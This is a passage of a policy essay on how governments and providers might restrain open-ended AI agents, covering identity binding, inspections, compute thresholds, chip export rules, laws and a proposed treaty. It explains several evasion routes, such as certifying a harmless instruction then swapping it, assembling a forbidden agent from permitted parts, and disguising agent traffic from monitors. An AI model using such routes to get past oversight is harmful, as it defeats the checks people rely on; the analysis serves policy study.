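Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents that would shape how agents deal with the world. One is identity binding, which means authenticating someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, or the system could reveal only that a real person is responsible.

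An identity check would let a provider link the shop owner's separate orders and make it harder for him to return under a new name. If providers shared their records, they could see when another provider had refused him. People harmed by his agent would also know whom to sue.

But he would pass the check, because he is who he claims to be and has no criminal record. The check would not show what he will do with the parts. Accountability deters people who expect to cause harm, but he sincerely believes his agent is safe.

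IDs may be more useful once the agent is running. An agent can't make money without banks, marketplaces and suppliers, and these could refuse to deal with one that has no recognised ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn others away from agents without certain safeguards, just as web browsers flag sites without a secure connection. An agent that nobody will trade with poses little threat to the economy, though it might still be able to hack.

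Agent IDs depend on wide adoption, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. An agent that logs in to its owner's bank account will look to the bank like its owner. If developers attach identity information to an agent's output, someone can strip out metadata and may be able to remove a watermark.

### An inspection of the finished agent

Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, a certifier could verify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has authorised, then issue a certificate and later revoke it. The certificate would apply to an *instance*, meaning one running copy with its own history, tools and memory. This makes sense because one customer can use a model as a translator while another uses the same model to run a company.

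Drexler's kind of system would be fairly easy to inspect, because its parts stay fixed after release. A composed agent also has a readable scaffold. If the shop owner submitted his finished system honestly, the inspector would need only minutes to find the instruction to make as much money as possible.

But he could pass by submitting the system with a harmless instruction and changing the instruction afterwards. The model, tools and program he then runs would be the same ones the inspector certified. An inspection before release therefore has to come with some check on how people use the system.

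Testing is also bad at finding rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 hours of work, and an inspector watches it for 1,000 hours. The inspector has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. If a thousand customers then run copies, one of the copies will do it roughly every ten hours. (This assumes the agent behaves the same way when someone is watching.)

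Chan and colleagues describe two tools that could help after release. An *oversight layer* lets someone intervene in an agent's actions, and a *rollback* undoes them. Unlike IDs, both are useful even if few other people adopt them. They suit a company whose managers want to catch mistakes, but the shop owner wanted an agent so that he wouldn't have to supervise anything. Somebody else would have to make him keep the oversight layer, or operate it for him. A rollback also can't undo the harm if the agent publishes a secret and a competitor reads it.

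### Telling a forbidden agent from a useful one

A service that refuses orders and an inspector who rejects agents both need a rule that excludes the shop owner's agent but allows, for example, a system that reorders medicines for a chain of pharmacies around the clock. The agent and the reordering system both run unsupervised with no end date. Drexler hopes research on agents will help locate the boundaries beyond which particular combinations of design and task become dangerous. Nobody has located them yet, so any rule written now has to use cruder criteria.

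Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality, and a program that predicts protein structures has intelligence without autonomy or generality. He proposes lighter rules for systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, and the strictest rules, including strict liability for harm, for systems that are strong in all three.

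This is close to what makes an agent worrying. The pharmacy system passes easily because it does only one thing. The rule also covers agents that can't modify themselves, which Drexler's narrower definition of an AGI agent leaves out. The difficult cases are general systems that work alone for a while, such as a coding assistant that someone leaves running for a week. All three properties come in degrees, and there is no agreed unit for measuring any of them.

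A composed agent causes a more serious problem. Suppose a regulator scores each of the three properties from 0 to 1 and forbids any system that scores at least 0.7 on all three. The scores below are invented.

| System | Intelligence | Generality | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that writes a plan and stops | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Permitted |
| Executor that carries out one step | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Permitted |
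| Program that keeps restarting them | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Permitted |
| All three joined together | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Forbidden |

The rule doesn't cover a system that scores low on even one property. But when someone joins several parts, the whole can score about as high on each property as the highest-scoring part. Three parts that are each permitted because they score low on a different property can therefore make a forbidden agent. Aguirre's test classifies the assembled agent correctly, but that agent may exist only on the shop owner's computer, and the companies that sold him the parts have broken no rule.

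A regulator could instead judge each part by what someone could build with it. The planner would fail that test, because adding a loop to turn it into an agent takes very little work. Almost every good general model would fail too, including those people use to translate letters. A rule for parts is therefore either too weak to stop the agent or strict enough to ban much of the useful technology.

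A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which avoids arguments about the model's properties. Developers can estimate the number before they start training, and a large training run needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Aguirre would also use thresholds, capping training at 10^27 operations and running systems at 10^20 operations a second. He would prohibit anything above either limit until countries agreed to lift it.

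Thresholds work badly on the composed agent because joining its parts takes no training. The rule doesn't apply if the model inside the agent is below the threshold, and if the model is above it, the rule applies to the company that trained the model, not to the customer who adds a loop. Even a customer who does some post-training uses very little computation. At the 400 trillion useful operations a second assumed earlier, a ten-hour job on one H100 takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, around seven million times less than a threshold of 10^26. Reaching Aguirre's speed limit would take about 100,000 H100s running at peak speed.

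A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. The regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but would then have to cover many more developers.

The two approaches work better together. A compute threshold could pick out the few models that would make a capable agent, and Aguirre's test could then apply to any system that uses one of them. The companies that host those models would be in a good position to apply the test, because they can see when a customer sends the same goal and a steadily growing record every hour for months, even if the loop runs somewhere else. This would probably catch the shop owner if he rented his planner and executor from the same company. Catching him would be harder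 if he used two companies, and impossible if he ran the models himself.

### Chips and model weights

Advanced chips are a promising target for restraint because they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. A government can tell manufacturers whom to supply and data centres whom to serve.

The United States tightened its limits on remote access to advanced AI chips on 19 November 2026, when a new export rule took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.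 A company that could not buy restricted chips might therefore rent them in another country.

Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, so a customer can't avoid it just by splitting the work between two connected sites.

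The rule depends on customer checks. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre establishes who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the supplier has to resolve this before going ahead. The rule also covers data centres that train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so those companies can't easily avoid it by having someone else do the training.

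None of this would affect the shop owner unless his company belonged to someone in a listed country. The checks cover ownership and location, not what the customer is building. BIS (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology. The rule suggests that governments could require customer checks for computing power on a large scale, and a future version could also require checks on purpose. But the rule might fail in court, since WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed new legislation.

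The 750-chip limit is also far too high to cover most agents. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s could perform just under 10^25 operations in a year, enough to train a substantial model, but an agent that runs a small model needs only one H100. The limit makes sense for identifying companies that train or serve models on a large scale, but it would miss an individual using an existing model.

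Hardware may make this problem worse. Drexler thinks there is "substantial reason" to believe that affordable, widely available computers could already support superintelligence with greater-than-human throughput. His report compares the basic functional capacity of the brain with a machine that performs a million billion operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of one H100. Such comparisons are very uncertain, and the best models of 2026 need more than one chip. But if he is even roughly right, restrictions on chips can only delay capable agents, because better software will eventually let them run on hardware that many people own.

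Even large shipments of chips are hard to follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. US Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and Commerce added the company to its list of restricted firms only in November 2026. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

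Weights are harder to control than chips because they are only data. A company that keeps its weights private can cut off a customer at any time. Once it publishes them, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so control over weights would delay the shop owner only until an equally capable open model came out.

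### What the law covered in December 2026

Large AI developers write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test models for and the precautions they will take if they find any. A company can delay a model under its framework, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. But the frameworks mostly concern a model's abilities rather than the goals individual customers give it, and companies can rewrite the frameworks.

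California's SB 53 makes part of this compulsory. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires reports of safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

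New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards, starting in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of activity. It bans uses such as social scoring and some forms of harmful manipulation. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. It will also require human oversight of systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, but the EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028,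 according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The shop owner's agent would be in a sensitive area only if it did something like screening job applicants. He could become responsible for a model by modifying it, but under the European Commission's guidelines this generally happens only when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is more than 200,000 times the computation his ten-hour job would use.

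In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and applies only to the companies that signed it.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Whom it mainly binds | Would it stop the shop owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Companies' own policies | The company itself | Only if the company withholds the model |
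| California's SB 53 | In force | Large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers | No |
| Illinois's law | Passed, with audits from 2028 | Large developers | No |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Model developers, and suppliers and users of systems in listed areas | Only if the agent enters a banned or sensitive area |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force | Chip suppliers and data centres | Only if he has an owner in a listed country |
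| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | No |

These measures regulate the companies that make powerful models, which is reasonable if the main danger comes from the models. They might reduce the risk from agents indirectly, for example if an audit leads a developer to improve its model's refusals. But none of them makes it illegal to build an open-ended agent on request. If the shop owner's agent commits fraud, ordinary fraud laws will apply to him, but by then the agent is already running.

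The bills before the US Congress mostly follow the same pattern. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that companies that only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest duties. Somebody who assembles an agent from rented services belongs to this group.

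One proposed change to the bill comes closer to Drexler's concern. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to require developers to disclose any use of AI to build new models largely without people, and to submit that use to audits. This would bring the largest development services under some supervision. Auditors could ask how such a service handles orders for agents, although the requirement itself concerns how companies build their models.

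The bill would also leave states free to write rules for people who deploy or use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state could therefore forbid its residents to run open-ended agents, but it would first have to define such agents, and a resident could still run one on a computer rented in another state.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. An agent that a customer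 set up to make money would probably not meet this standard until it was already attacking computers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stronger restraint. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes writes that their two companion bills would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. If a ban on superintelligence worked, the shop owner could not get a superintelligent agent from anyone. He could still build a less capable agent with any existing model below the threshold, and the bills would not stop him from giving it an open-ended goal.

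Another proposal would require every AI company to get a federal charter, and would let inspectors order emergency shutdowns. The proposal doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A definition that included everyone who assembles an agent would cover a great many small businesses, while a narrow one would leave out the shop owner.

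These are still proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in several kinds of AI law but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

### A treaty between countries

A national ban would leave the shop owner free to order his agent from abroad. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised, published a draft international agreement that is meant to close this gap. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller runs above a lower threshold. They would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor, and restrict research that would make superintelligence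 easier to build.

The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so someone who secretly kept a cluster just below the chip limit would need about five years to reach 10^24. Better training methods would let that person do more with the same chips, which weakens any fixed threshold. The restriction on research addresses this problem, but it also makes the treaty far more intrusive than a chip rule, because governments would have to control what scientists investigate and publish.

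Even this treaty would not stop the shop owner from assembling an agent, because his one H100 is below the limit and he trains nothing large. It would protect people from him by keeping the available models too weak to make a superintelligent agent. It would therefore have to take effect before anyone publishes a model strong enough to make one. After that, protecting people from him would require finding and deleting copies of the model, or monitoring a very large number of small computers.

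Ngo's warning against relying on global coordination applies to any such agreement. But in *Comments on CAIS*, he also attributes to Drexler the more hopeful view that AI services could make prevention much easier by improving coordination and surveillance, if people can muster the political will.

The hopeful view has some merit, because looking for violations of a rule is a bounded task and services could do a lot of it. They could compare a data centre's declared work with its power use, search shipping records for missing chips, or check treaty proposals for loopholes. Governments have begun to collect some of the information needed. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

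However, services can also help people evade detection, for example by splitting an order into innocent-looking parts or making an agent's traffic look like ordinary work. Somebody also has to stop the agents that monitoring misses. If this requires a system that pursues an unknown opponent for months, the police may need something very like the agent they are trying to prevent. They could divide the pursuit into bounded jobs with human approval between them, but that would work only if they had time to wait for the approvals.

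Small forbidden agents would also be hard to find because there would be so many legitimate ones. Suppose 10 million agents are in use and 100 of them are forbidden. A monitoring service that catches 99 percent of the forbidden agents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would flag 99 forbidden agents and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1 percent of its warnings would be correct. Better services could reduce the number of false alarms, but that would still leave one forbidden agent undetected.

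Recent American policy mostly supports Ngo's doubts. The government published a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, never enforced it, and rescinded it in November 2026. WilmerHale sees signs that government departments are split over whether to issue the new rule on remote access. If one government has this much trouble settling its own chip policy, rivals will probably find it harder to agree on agents.

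Public concern has grown, which could help. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the 2026 midterm elections in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Landes points out that the local ballot measures on data centres were mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Voters who want lower electricity prices won't necessarily support letting foreign inspectors into laboratories.

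Ngo is probably right that no country should rely on a treaty to stop every small agent. The view he attributes to Drexler is more convincing for very large models, because only a few organisations can train them and their data centres are easy to find. A treaty that stopped only some attempts could also be worth having, because it could still prevent a lot of harm if the original danger was high. As Ngo remarks in another context, cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth does more good than cutting a 5 percent risk by nine-tenths.

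### What restraint would cost

As agents get cheaper to build, more people can build them, and preventing dangerous ones requires more intrusive surveillance. If a dangerous agent needs 10,000 chips, inspectors can visit a limited number of data centres and leave everyone else alone, but if it needs only one, they have to know what people do on their own computers.

Even the milder measures affect privacy. A company can only notice that the shop owner is running a loop by examining his requests over several months and connecting them across accounts. The same records would contain medical questions, business plans and political opinions from millions of other customers. Having an intermediary hold customers' identities, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would reduce this problem but make the intermediary an attractive target for hackers and governments.

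Restraint also gives power to whoever decides on the exceptions. A government that banned capable agents might exempt its own army or intelligence services, which would then have a capability nobody else could match. If it also banned open-weight models, everyone would depend on the few companies that host closed ones. Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed, according to Broadband Breakfast. Their involvement may have made the laws more workable, but it is a reason to be careful about giving the same companies a veto over what everyone else can build.

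The charter proposal is meant to limit this kind of power by letting a company own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. It would also put representatives of labour and the public on company boards. These measures would not help much against a government that abused its own monitoring system. Guarding against that would take courts and independent inspectors with the authority to examine the government's agents.

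The lost benefits are hard to estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would increase tax revenue. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to estimate the benefits lost by banning open-ended agents.

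Drexler's argument that agents offer no compelling value is more useful here than against the demand premise, because it suggests that most people would lose little if they couldn't have one. The shop owner could still use services to find products, write advertisements and handle orders. He would have to make some decisions himself, which would be a real burden on him but a small loss to society.

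The larger loss would come from setting the limit with a wide safety margin. A regulator who can't tell exactly where the danger begins will have to forbid some systems that are probably safe, such as a coding assistant that works unattended for a week or a hospital system that moves staff between clinics. Defenders would also be less secure if the rule forbade agents that search their software for flaws day and night.
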